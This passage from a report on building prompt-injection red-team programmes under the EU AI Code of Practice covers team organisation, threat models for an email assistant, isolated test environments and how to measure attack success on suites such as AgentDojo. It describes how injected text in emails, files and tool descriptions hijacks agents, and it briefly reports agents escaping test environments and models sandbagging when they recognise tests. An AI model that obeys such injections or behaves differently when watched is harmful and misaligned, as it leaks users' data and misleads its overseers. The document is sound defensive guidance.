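The critics are right, though, that if the assistant doesn't need its mail tool, the developer should remove it before paying for red-teaming.

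### What a programme can claim

A red team should not claim that a product is immune to prompt injection. It can report how much work an attack took and how much damage a successful one could do. If a team has two weeks to extract a salary list and a tester succeeds on the ninth day, the attack took nine days of that team's work. If nobody succeeds, the developer knows only that a similar team would need more than two weeks. Either result applies only to the version the team attacked.

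A developer might limit the damage by letting the assistant write only to addresses inside the company. The team should try to get round that limit before the developer relies on it. David C advises that if the developer cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the product may not be a good use for a language model.

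## How developers organise a permanent red team

A red-team result such as "nobody got the salary list out in two weeks" means little unless the reader knows who tried, what they could see and what they were allowed to test. A developer decides most of this when it sets up the team. Microsoft and OpenAI have each described how their red teams work.

### Microsoft's team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and inputs that fool older machine-learning systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

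The team starts with the harm a product could cause, given what it can do and where people use it, and works backwards to how an attacker might cause it. In one example, which closely resembles the email assistant, a scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and an assistant that summarises the user's mail shows her a malicious link. For each attack, the team describes the system, the person it is imitating, the steps, the weakness and the impact.

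Simple attacks, especially when combined, often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones. In one operation the testers used hand-written injections to discover a product's internal functions, got the product to write a script that ran those functions, and extracted private user data. A test of the model alone would probably have missed this. The weakness in a video-processing product was an outdated software component unrelated to language models, so a red team also needs people who know ordinary application security.

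As the number of products grew, testing everything by hand became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that produces variations of an attack, runs them and scores the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times, because the same message may fail once and succeed the next time. People still choose the targets, design multi-step attacks and judge results that need specialist knowledge. The red team only finds weaknesses. Product teams have the resources to fix them, and partner teams run the safety benchmarks.

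### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has automated more of its red-teaming. It trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models by sending a prompt, checking the response and trying again. Its researchers told MIT Technology Review, in *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), that human teams struggle to keep up by themselves now that agents work with files, websites and other people's code.

OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from anything it ships so that real attackers cannot use it. Microsoft gives PyRIT away, even though PyRIT can jailbreak models automatically. The difference makes some sense, because PyRIT relies on other models to write new attacks, while GPT-Red is itself a model trained to attack.

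### How far to trust these accounts

A developer's own account of how its red team works is good evidence that the approach is workable. Microsoft ran a central red team across a hundred products, and a provider setting up its own team can learn from the kinds of weakness Microsoft's team found.

The account is much weaker evidence that the team finds the weaknesses that matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many weaknesses the product teams fixed or whether the red team ever stopped a launch, and nobody can count the weaknesses it missed. Their figures also end in October 2024, before most of today's agents existed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July 2026 model, failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but OpenAI had trained it to resist GPT-Red, so an attacker with other methods might do better.

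Companies also choose what to publish and when. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's description of how its work fits the Code. The description may still be accurate, but a company writing for its regulator is unlikely to dwell on what went badly. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed earlier cases and found it unclear what companies meant by red-teaming. They thought the practice could be valuable, but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

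So the accounts are most useful as a source of designs to copy. Each provider has to find out for itself whether its team is any good, partly by letting outsiders attack the same product and seeing what the team missed.

### The charter and its executive owner

The programme starts with a charter, a short document signed by senior management. It should state what the team may test, what budget it has, whom it reports to, who must respond to its findings and when it can delay a release.

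Companies' published safety frameworks are weakest on risk ownership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks. Ten got at least 50 per cent for explaining how the developer decides whether to go ahead with a model, but nine got 25 per cent or less for defining who owns the risks. Only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners, who are senior executives. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer but did not specify whether that person owned all the risks or advised those who did. The scores cover only published frameworks, so some companies may have clearer rules internally.

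Under Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, signatories must define four responsibilities for systemic risk and describe in their safety framework how these are allocated. The Code also sets out an example arrangement. Signatories that adopt it, as appropriate to their risks, are presumed to have allocated responsibilities properly. This part of the Code does not mention red teams, so the last column of the table below is this report's suggestion.

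| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's model arrangement | Part in an injection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body | Reads the team's reports and asks why serious findings are still open |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of activities such as research or products | Pay for fixes and answer for what remains unfixed |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer | Runs the red team |
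| Assurance | An internal audit function, with outside help as appropriate | Checks that the team does what its charter promises |

The person named as responsible for prompt injection has to get weaknesses fixed. The red team should report to someone else.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 in detail. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. A provider should go through the checklist before management signs the charter.

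Commitment 8 also requires the management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook when budgeting for a team of testers, but red-teaming can require a lot of it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a scale similar to some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training.

### Independence from product teams

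A red team that reports to the head of product depends on someone who has a launch date to meet. That person can undermine the team's work without suppressing any findings, for example by asking it to put off testing a new calendar tool until next quarter.

Separating the red team from the engineers also has drawbacks. Testers who never talk to the engineers waste days on features that are about to be removed, and their findings surprise engineers who have no time set aside to fix the problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous collaboration between attackers and defenders, known as purple teaming, may make a product harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would.

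Testers can probably sit with the product engineers every day and remain independent, provided that product managers do not choose the targets, edit the findings or decide the testers' pay. The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include incentives and enough independence for risk staff to give an unbiased assessment.

### The inventory

Before it attacks anything, the team needs to list, for each product, every place where the model reads text that an outsider could have written and every tool the model can use.

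For the email assistant, the sources include message bodies, subject lines, attachments, file names and the documents in the store. For each, the team notes who can write to it and whether the user sees the same text as the model. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) lists emails, web pages, code repositories and tool responses as places attackers can hide instructions. Tool responses are easy to overlook because they look like output from the developer's own software, but a search tool returns text that strangers have put on the web.

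The list should also include input formats. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of instructions appeared in an image. If the assistant can read scanned invoices, the scans need a separate entry.

For each tool, the team records what it can read, change or send; whose permissions it uses; and whether a person must approve its actions. The best source is the product's live configuration, because product managers tend to describe the features they launched and may not remember a connector that someone added for a trial customer.

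A model provider should also list the connectors it offers its customers, the common kinds of tool it knows they use, and the agents its own staff use.

### The threat model

The threat model combines the two lists into attacks worth trying. Here is a short one for the email assistant.

| Attacker | Entry point | Tool | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who knows the user's address | Hidden text in an incoming message | File tool, then mail tool | A private file leaves the company |
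| A scammer | An incoming message | None | The summary contains a malicious link, and the user clicks it |
| A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox | A reply in an existing conversation | Mail tool | The accounts department receives false payment details in the user's name |
| A colleague with no access to salary data | A document in a shared folder | File tool, then mail tool | The colleague receives a file that only the user may open |
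| Someone who wants to reach many companies | An attachment | Mail tool | The assistant sends the attachment to the user's contacts, whose own assistants read it |
| The user | The chat box | File tool | The assistant opens a folder that her employer told it to leave alone |

A table like this quickly shows the limits of a proposed defence. If the developer lets the assistant write only to addresses inside the company, the stranger no longer receives the file by email, but the colleague still does. Removing the mail tool would stop the colleague from receiving it too, but would do nothing about the scammer's link. The attachment that spreads from one assistant to the next deserves special attention from a model provider because it comes closest to the Act's idea of a risk that spreads along the value chain.

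The team then ranks the rows by the worst harm each could cause and by how easily the attacker could reach the entry point. It can look for gaps by comparing its list with others, such as OpenAI's test scenarios. According to The Hacker News, these include fraudulent payment instructions, the theft of cloud credentials and the disabling of two-factor authentication.

Some attacks are not worth trying on the current model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand instructions written in an unusual encoding, so testing it with them would probably waste time, but a larger model may understand them. The team should therefore keep a list of the attacks it has set aside, with the reason for each, and review it when the model changes.

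### Who does the work

Attack researchers invent new methods and try them by hand. They need to understand mail servers, permissions and web browsers as well as language models. Engineers then automate what works, so the team can run a promising attack in hundreds of variations and repeat it on the next version.

Domain experts judge whether a result matters. An accountant can tell whether a payment instruction would get past a finance department, while a tester may only be able to guess. Knowledge of a language is also a form of expertise. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in four languages, resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, but the testers were unsure whether this would hold for languages with less training data. Few companies can employ experts for every language and region. Microsoft now works with universities and regional specialists through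 an External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

Someone has to triage the reports by reproducing each weakness, merging duplicates and sending the result to the right owner. Automation adds to this work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of findings may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Developers therefore have good reason to count distinct weaknesses. Those that train a model on their red team's findings, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red's, also have good reason to retest it afterwards.

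Finally, a liaison works with the product and security departments to learn about new features early enough for the team to test them, and to make sure an engineer is assigned to each finding. Without a liaison, the researchers have to follow up with those departments themselves.

The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. Appendix 3.4 lists examples of suitable qualifications, which include a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, and three years' work in a relevant field. These are only examples, so a tester with no degree who has spent years breaking into mail systems could well qualify.

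### What testers need access to

Suppose the team sends the email assistant 400 malicious messages and none succeeds. The engineers then switch off the filter that screens incoming mail, and 60 of the same messages succeed. The team has found a weakness it would have missed by testing only the finished product. The model itself is fairly easy to hijack and the product depends on the filter, so anyone who gets past it has a good chance of getting the file.

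Testers therefore need the system prompt, a description of the safeguards, and versions of the product with some safeguards turned off. Appendix 3.4 of the Code goes further and requires adequate access to the model, which may include its internal calculations and its chain of thought (the working notes it produces before answering), as well as the version with the fewest safety mitigations. For testing harmful requests, that version is usually one the developer has not trained to refuse. For testing injection, a more useful version may be one without the filter, or without the training to prioritise the developer's instructions over the text of an email.

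Some tests should still start from the outside, with only the information a stranger would have. Otherwise the team may spend its time on attacks that only an insider could devise. A less-protected model is also dangerous if it leaks, so under the Code, signatories are to consider the security risks of giving testers access to such a model and protect the evaluations accordingly.

A red team needs enough time as much as it needs access. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This figure is an example rather than a fixed minimum, but a provider that hands over the model one week before launch will struggle to justify its schedule.

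Independent testers should also get adequate access, information and time. Under Appendix 3.5, they need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and secure ways of handling information. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. A security firm that earns most of its income from one provider might not meet that definition.

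The provider also may not store or analyse the outside testers' inputs and the model's outputs without the testers' express permission, so if it wants to turn their successful attacks into regression tests, it should settle that in the contract. It should also start looking for testers early. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. With another 20 for the tests themselves, the total is eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations.

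### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement list the systems, accounts and data that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, the hours when someone is on call, and the person who can stop a test. They also set out what to do when something unexpected happens. For example, a tester who comes across a real customer's email should stop, note how it happened without copying the message, and call the person who can stop the test.

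Developers need separate permission to test other companies' systems. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office that was run by an AI agent from another company, Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised in a simulation before it attacked the live machine. It then cut the price of one item, listed an expensive item at the same low price and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws afterwards. The rules for such a test should state in advance whether real customers' orders are in scope and who will correct any that are affected.

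The security department should know when tests are running, or it may investigate them as real attacks. It can agree to some unannounced tests, to see whether its staff notice, as long as one senior person in the department knows about them.

### Why the test environment is a hazard

An injection test tries to make a capable agent with access to tools follow hostile instructions. When the test succeeds, the agent behaves just as it would in a real attack. For example, if the instructions are to email the company's salary list to an outside address and the mail tool is connected to a real mail server, the list will be sent outside the company.

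Agents can also cause harm in a test without an attacker's help, as they did in the 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tests that reached real organisations. A red team's environment therefore has to contain its own agents, whoever instructs them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen cited the summer 2026 cases of agents escaping their environments when she spoke about international cooperation on AI safety.

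The first step is to isolate the test environment. It should block all outside connections by default, and its mail tool should deliver only to a fake server inside it. Before each series of tests, and after any change to the network, an engineer should check the isolation by trying to reach the outside from within, rather than rely on a written statement. The Code lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution, among its protections against models that copy themselves out, and the same tools can isolate red-team tests.

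Every password, key and document in the test environment should be a dummy. The salary list contains invented people, and the credentials don't work outside the environment. The team can also set the credentials to raise an alarm if anyone tries to use them elsewhere, which gives it a second chance to notice that the isolation has failed.

The test environment should log every tool call and attempted connection in a place where the agent cannot change the records. Someone has to watch those logs during the test and be able to stop it, because reading them days later would be too late to contain an agent that had escaped. The team should treat any attempt to leave the environment as a finding, even if it was blocked.

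All this makes the test less realistic. A fake mail server has no third-party spam filter, and an invented mailbox lacks ten years of old messages. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use. The team can make the copy more detailed and then check selected attacks on the live product, with test accounts and a tester at the keyboard. It should not open the test environment to the internet to make it more realistic.

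### When to test

Developers should run some tests on a fixed schedule, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same. Most tests should start automatically whenever the developer introduces a new model, adds a tool or connector, or changes the system prompt or filter, and whenever a new attack is published.

How much the team tests depends on what prompted the test. After a small change to the email assistant's system prompt, the team can run its regression tests overnight. When the assistant gains the calendar tool, the team adds rows to the threat model and spends some days manually testing injections in calendar invitations. A new model justifies working through the whole threat model again, including the attacks the team had set aside. When someone publishes a new kind of injection, the team should try it within a day or two, because others will try it too. Fixes also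 need testing, because they can introduce new weaknesses.

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories can set the trigger points for their lighter evaluations by time, stage of development, computing power, the number or type of users, or "affordances", which include the tools a model can use. Automated tests are enough for these evaluations, which do not have to meet the requirements for staff, access and time in Appendix 3.

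Developers must carry out a full assessment before they put the model on the market, and again if their reasons for considering its risks acceptable no longer hold. The Code's examples include material changes such as access to additional tools, new uses of the model, and serious incidents or near misses. A new connector may call for a lighter test or a full assessment, depending on how much it changes. Someone has to decide each time, and the red team's lead should record the reason.

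### Authority to delay a release

A serious weakness is hardest to raise when the team finds it a few days before launch. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If not, they must restrict or withhold it, add mitigations and assess it again. The Code leaves that decision to the provider and does not give red teams a veto. Most injection findings will fall well short of systemic risk, so the provider needs its own rule for handling them.

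If the red team can only advise, an executive with a launch date can ignore its findings. A permanent veto would prevent this, but testers see a product's weaknesses more clearly than its value, and a team that can stop any launch will face pressure to find nothing.

A temporary hold is probably better. The charter lets the head of the red team stop a release for, say, five working days. After that, only a named executive above the product's own management can approve the release, and they must give the board committee written reasons. The executive may well be right to approve it, but they will think harder about the risk if their name is on the decision.

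The charter should also define in advance what justifies a hold, because the launch date will influence any definition written in launch week. For the email assistant, this could be any reproducible attack that sends a private file to someone the user has not approved to see it.

### A smaller version

A small provider cannot hire a separate person for every role. It could start with a lead who does attack research and triage, and an engineer who automates the tests. A product engineer can act as liaison for a few hours a week. Free tools such as PyRIT reduce the programming needed, and the provider can hire domain experts by the day.

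Under the Code's rules on responsibility, a small or medium-sized company can give oversight to one member of its supervisory board instead of a committee. The board itself can provide assurance by periodically assessing the company's risk management, for instance by approving the review of its safety framework. The company still needs at least one executive for support and monitoring. It can ask the AI Office for help with arranging outside evaluations. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has put an example framework for the Code into the public domain, with sections on the qualifications and resources of evaluation teams. METR warns that the text does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, so a company should adapt it.

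A smaller team should first reduce the number of products and attacks it covers. It can test the three most serious threats in its threat model thoroughly and record that it has not tested the others. It should not save money on isolation, because an agent that escapes from a small company's test can do as much harm as one that escapes from a large company's. The red-team lead should not report to someone whose bonus depends on the launch, although this is harder to avoid in a small company. The board member responsible for oversight can at least speak to the lead regularly without the head of product present.

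## Fixed test suites and how to measure attack success

A fixed test suite uses the same tasks and attacks whatever defence is being tested. It takes little work to run, because an engineer can start several hundred cases in the evening and read the results the next morning. The output is usually one percentage, the attack success rate. This rate depends on the model, the tasks, the wording of the attacks, the software around the model and the number of tries, although people often quote it as if it described the model alone.

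### How AgentDojo works

Kolluri and colleagues tested their protected agents on AgentDojo, which many other researchers also use. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments, each filled with invented data. The office, for example, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, and the agent gets tools to read and change them.

Each test case combines a user task with an injection task. The user might ask how many appointments she has on 15 May, while the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. The test software puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write to and the agent will read, such as the description of a calendar event. When the agent has finished, one short program checks whether it did what the user asked, and another checks whether it sent the security code to the outside address.

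Both checks are ordinary code. A language model could judge the results more flexibly, but Debenedetti and colleagues decided against one because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

In each environment, the software pairs user tasks with injection tasks. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and the whole increase is in the office environment, which grew from 240 pairs to 560. In the 2024 tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92 per cent of the cases set in Slack, a messaging service for teams. Slack's share of all cases has since fallen from 17 to 11 per cent, so the overall success rate could differ between versions even if the model didn't change.

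Small changes in wording can also affect the success rate. GPT-4o followed the injected text in 47.7 per cent of cases when the text correctly named both the model and the user, 45.8 per cent when it named neither, and 23.2 per cent when it got the user's name wrong.

Debenedetti and colleagues expected researchers to add attacks tailored to each defence rather than use AgentDojo as a fixed suite, but many just run an attack that comes with the software. *Heads of Security* (2026) and *SecOPD*, for example, report results for the same ready-made attack.

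### Newer suites for coding and browsing

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work in the command line. Its suite has 40 tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software, and 56 attack scenarios, such as stealing a login key or creating an administrator account. The attacks appear in files, file names, settings and the output of other programs. The agent can run any command inside an isolated container.

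Across 19 models and 26,220 attack runs without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6 per cent according to a language model acting as judge and 15.4 per cent according to automatic checks. The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the study, was at 12.6 per cent. The results don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5 did what the attacker wanted in 26.3 per cent of the runs with an attack and completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of them. It must therefore have done both in at least a fifth of these runs. In those cases, the user would have received the work she asked for and had little reason to suspect an attack.

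WASP, a 2025 suite for agents that use a web browser, is smaller. *Heads of Security* reports that it has 37 tasks without attacks and 84 attack cases, set in Reddit and in GitLab, a site where programmers share code. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) starts from observed injections, keeping their text but rewriting the rest of the page to protect privacy.

### The American hijacking tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of "agent hijacking", its term for indirect prompt injection against agents. It tested the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now obsolete, but the tests still show how much a result can depend on the choice of attacks.

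CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains the method. CAISI staff first fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more serious injection tasks, such as running an untrusted program and sending out all of a user's cloud files. With the UK AI Security Institute, they then wrote new attacks against the model, using a random selection of the office tasks. They tested those attacks on other office tasks they had held back, so an attack could not do well just because it was fitted to one task.

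The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases, and the strongest new one in 81 per cent. A developer who had run only the published suite would have thought the model fairly safe. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, although the testers had developed them only for the office one.

CAISI also looked separately at five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. The staff recommended looking at the rate for each task, since a rare theft of files may matter more than a frequent harmless email. When they tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent.

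CAISI later found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which also reports that contestants broke all 13 models they attacked. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, cited the hijacking research in a request for information on securing AI agents (Federal Register, 2026).

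### Which rate to report

"Attack success rate" can refer to several calculations. In the table, a scenario is one combination of a user task and an attacker's goal.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt (p) | successful attempts ÷ all attempts |
| Success within k attempts | 1 − (1 − p)^k, if the attempts are independent |
| Success per scenario | scenarios with at least one success ÷ all scenarios |
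| Usefulness without attack | user tasks completed with no injection present ÷ all user tasks |
| False alarm rate of a filter | harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items |

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is therefore (1 − p)^k, and the probability that the attacker succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

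Even a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt gives the attacker about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, and 39 per cent in 100. At 8.5 per cent per attempt, the chance in 10 attempts is about 59 per cent. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can easily make 100 attempts.

Suppose the team makes 10 attempts at each of 20 scenarios on the email assistant, and 20 of the 200 attempts succeed, so success per attempt is 10 per cent. If all the successes came from two scenarios that worked every time, success per scenario is also 10 per cent, and the developer has two serious weaknesses to fix. If every scenario worked once, success per scenario is 100 per cent. The formula gives 65 per cent, which is wrong in both cases. A report should state what the team counted and how many attempts it allowed.

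The table includes the last two rows because a defence can stop every attack by making the agent useless. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with a filter that looks for injections. The filter cut the attack success rate from 57.7 to 8 per cent, but it also cut the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack from 83 to 41.5 per cent. Debenedetti and colleagues had seen the same problem with a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged something, and they attributed it to false alarms.

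Even a low false alarm rate can be a nuisance. If a company receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them blocks 100 real messages. If only one malicious email arrives that day, almost every alert is false, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

### Why real attempts are not independent

If each attempt has a 57 per cent chance of success, the formula predicts that at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, but CAISI measured a success rate of 80 per cent. One reason is that the 57 per cent was an average of easy and hard tasks. Repetition helps little with a task the model almost never carries out, so a calculation from the average overstates how much the attacker gains from trying again.

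Attempts at a single task can also depend on one another. Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so testers may learn little more from sending an identical message 100 times than from sending it once.

A real attacker probably wouldn't send the same message 100 times. If the assistant ignores an instruction in a supplier's query, the attacker can put one in an invoice next, and each failure may help with the next attempt. In that case, the chance of success rises with every try, and the formula gives too low a figure. The company could also notice the odd emails and block the sender, which would make the figure too high.

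The outcomes of attacks on different users are also linked, because the users share a model and often a filter. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker who writes to 1,000 users of the same assistant can expect about five successes, but the actual number could be none or several hundred. For a model provider, several hundred successes could become a systemic risk.

### What zero successes can prove

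If 300 independent attempts all fail, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent. At a rate of exactly 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, which is just below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.75 per cent for the 400 failed messages in the earlier example. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

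A success rate of 1 per cent is still a concern, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the salary list. The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts were independent and came from the same pool as future attacks. If the team sent ten messages 30 times each, it tested only ten ideas, and the real upper limit on the success rate of a new idea is much higher.

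### Does the test measure what it should?

Appendix 3.1 of the Code (Samwald et al.) lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as the three requirements for rigorous tests. Internal validity means that when a suite records a successful attack, the injection actually caused it, and when it records a failed attack, the model resisted it.

Published suites have both overstated and understated attack success. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool controlled by the attacker, but its software added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped this, the success rate fell from about 70 to 9.25 per cent.

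They also found faults in AgentDojo. In some cases the injected text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could complete the user's task. One check failed the agent if it sent the right message to the right person and then sent an extra one. With these faults corrected, the share of user tasks GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 per cent.

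A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the lowest rate in their study, 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that stopped early when they hit a spending limit. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack, but often because it put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The researchers therefore told the model not to ask for clarification. A red team should read a sample of the failed attacks to see why they failed.

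Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. AgentDojo's strict check requires the agent to reach the attacker's goal with the right details. *Render Before Reading* also counts attempts that got a detail wrong. If the email assistant tries to send the salary list to a mistyped address, the strict check doesn't count it, but the developer should still want to know about it.

Language-model judges need to be checked against human judges. In a blinded comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the verdicts of a three-model panel closely matched the human ones, but the single judge they tested matched them much less closely and tended to miss successful attacks.

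### Does the result carry over to real use?

External validity is harder to achieve because a suite covers only some of the places where an attacker can put text. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed the same injected text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. An attacker might control the description if a developer installs a connector from an untrusted source.

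For Gemini 3 Flash, the average attack success rate was 8.8 per cent through the tool's output and 74.6 per cent through its description. For GPT-4.1, it was 54.9 per cent through the output and 6.8 per cent through the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, the model that was safer on one route was less safe on the other. Testing only the output understated the higher of a model's two rates by an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4 because the large gaps were concentrated in a few models.

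The software around the model also affects attack success. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets a model run one command at a time. They then repeated some of the successful attacks in one or both of two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Of the 456 repeat runs, 102 (22 per cent) succeeded. Some of that drop would probably have happened in the same software, since a model may resist an attack that succeeded before. But a provider that tests in its own research software and sells a different product should repeat at least part of the suite in the product.

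Some browser agents read a page's code and others look at a screenshot, and converting a page from one form to the other can alter or remove the injection. *BrowseSafe++* also warns that injections on real websites can differ from those in a benchmark, so the score may not predict how an agent performs after release.

### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

AgentDojo has been public since June 2024. If its test cases, or discussions of them, end up in a model's training data, the model may resist those particular attacks without resisting similar ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could largely rule this out for GPT-4o because its training data ended in October 2023, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a 2026 model.

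A provider can search its training data for the test text, which outside researchers usually can't do. It can also rewrite each attack with new names and wording but the same goal. If many more of the rewritten attacks succeed, the model has probably learned the published ones. A private set of cases also helps, as long as nobody tunes the model to pass it.

A model might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, such as "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below one's ability. In an injection test, the model might ignore an instruction in an obviously fake mailbox but follow it in a real one. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training may have taught the model to be careful around familiar test material.

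Researchers don't yet have a dependable way to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* records that the organisation recommended work on this problem in agents in its response to the American request for information. In the meantime, a red team can run the same attacks in a crude mailbox and in a realistic one with years of ordinary messages. It can also search the model's working notes for remarks about being tested, though finding none does not prove that the model was unaware.

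### Can someone else repeat it?

The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can show it through independent repetition, by using public tools, or by securely giving the AI Office the data and code. AgentDojo does well on reproducibility because CAISI has published its improvements to the benchmark, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* provides a version that anyone can install and run.

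Two teams can still run the same suite under different conditions. *Heads of Security* limited each AgentDojo run to 12,288 tokens in total, while *SecOPD* allowed some models up to 32,768 and others 16,384. An agent that runs out of tokens may finish neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which makes it look less useful and more secure.

Models can also become unavailable before testing is complete, which is why Nguyen and colleagues never measured how well Claude 3 Haiku did without attacks. A provider should record the exact model version, the suite version, the system prompt, the tools and every limit, and keep access to old models for as long as it may have to defend their results.

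### Where a fixed suite is useful

Fixed suites work well as regression tests, but one run per case isn't enough. If an attack used to succeed in 8.5 per cent of attempts and the same weakness returns unchanged, a single run has a 91.5 per cent chance of missing it. The team would need 34 independent runs for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

Fixed suites are also good for comparing versions, but small differences can be due to chance. On 629 cases, success rates of 5 and 4 per cent are about 31 and 25 successful attacks, and a gap of six could easily appear between two runs of the same model. The team should also check which cases changed, because the overall rate can stay at 5 per cent when an old attack stops working and a new, more damaging one starts to work.

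When the team adds cases, it should report results on the old set separately for at least one release, so that readers don't mistake a harder suite for a weaker model. Signatories can use a fixed suite for the Code's lighter evaluations, but Appendix 3 applies if they rely on the same results in the full assessment before launch.

A fixed test suite cannot show that a product resists attackers who adapt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple defence that rewrites what a tool returns and leaves out anything suspicious. It stopped every standard AgentDojo attack on GPT-4o, but in the Slack environment, attacks disguised as harmless information or revised in response to the defence succeeded in 30 per cent of cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A filter cut the standard attack's success rate from under 10 per cent to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks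 completed without attack from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. Newly generated attacks still succeeded in 8.2 per cent of cases, a higher rate than the standard attack's without the filter.

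## Adaptive attacks by machines and by people

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and it never worked. They then let a program revise the attack over up to 800 tries per test case. The program succeeded in 75 per cent of cases against the same model on the same tasks.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises against a particular defence until it works or the budget runs out. Either a program or a person can do the revising. Programs and people find different weaknesses, so a provider has to decide how much to spend on each.

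### How an automated attacker works

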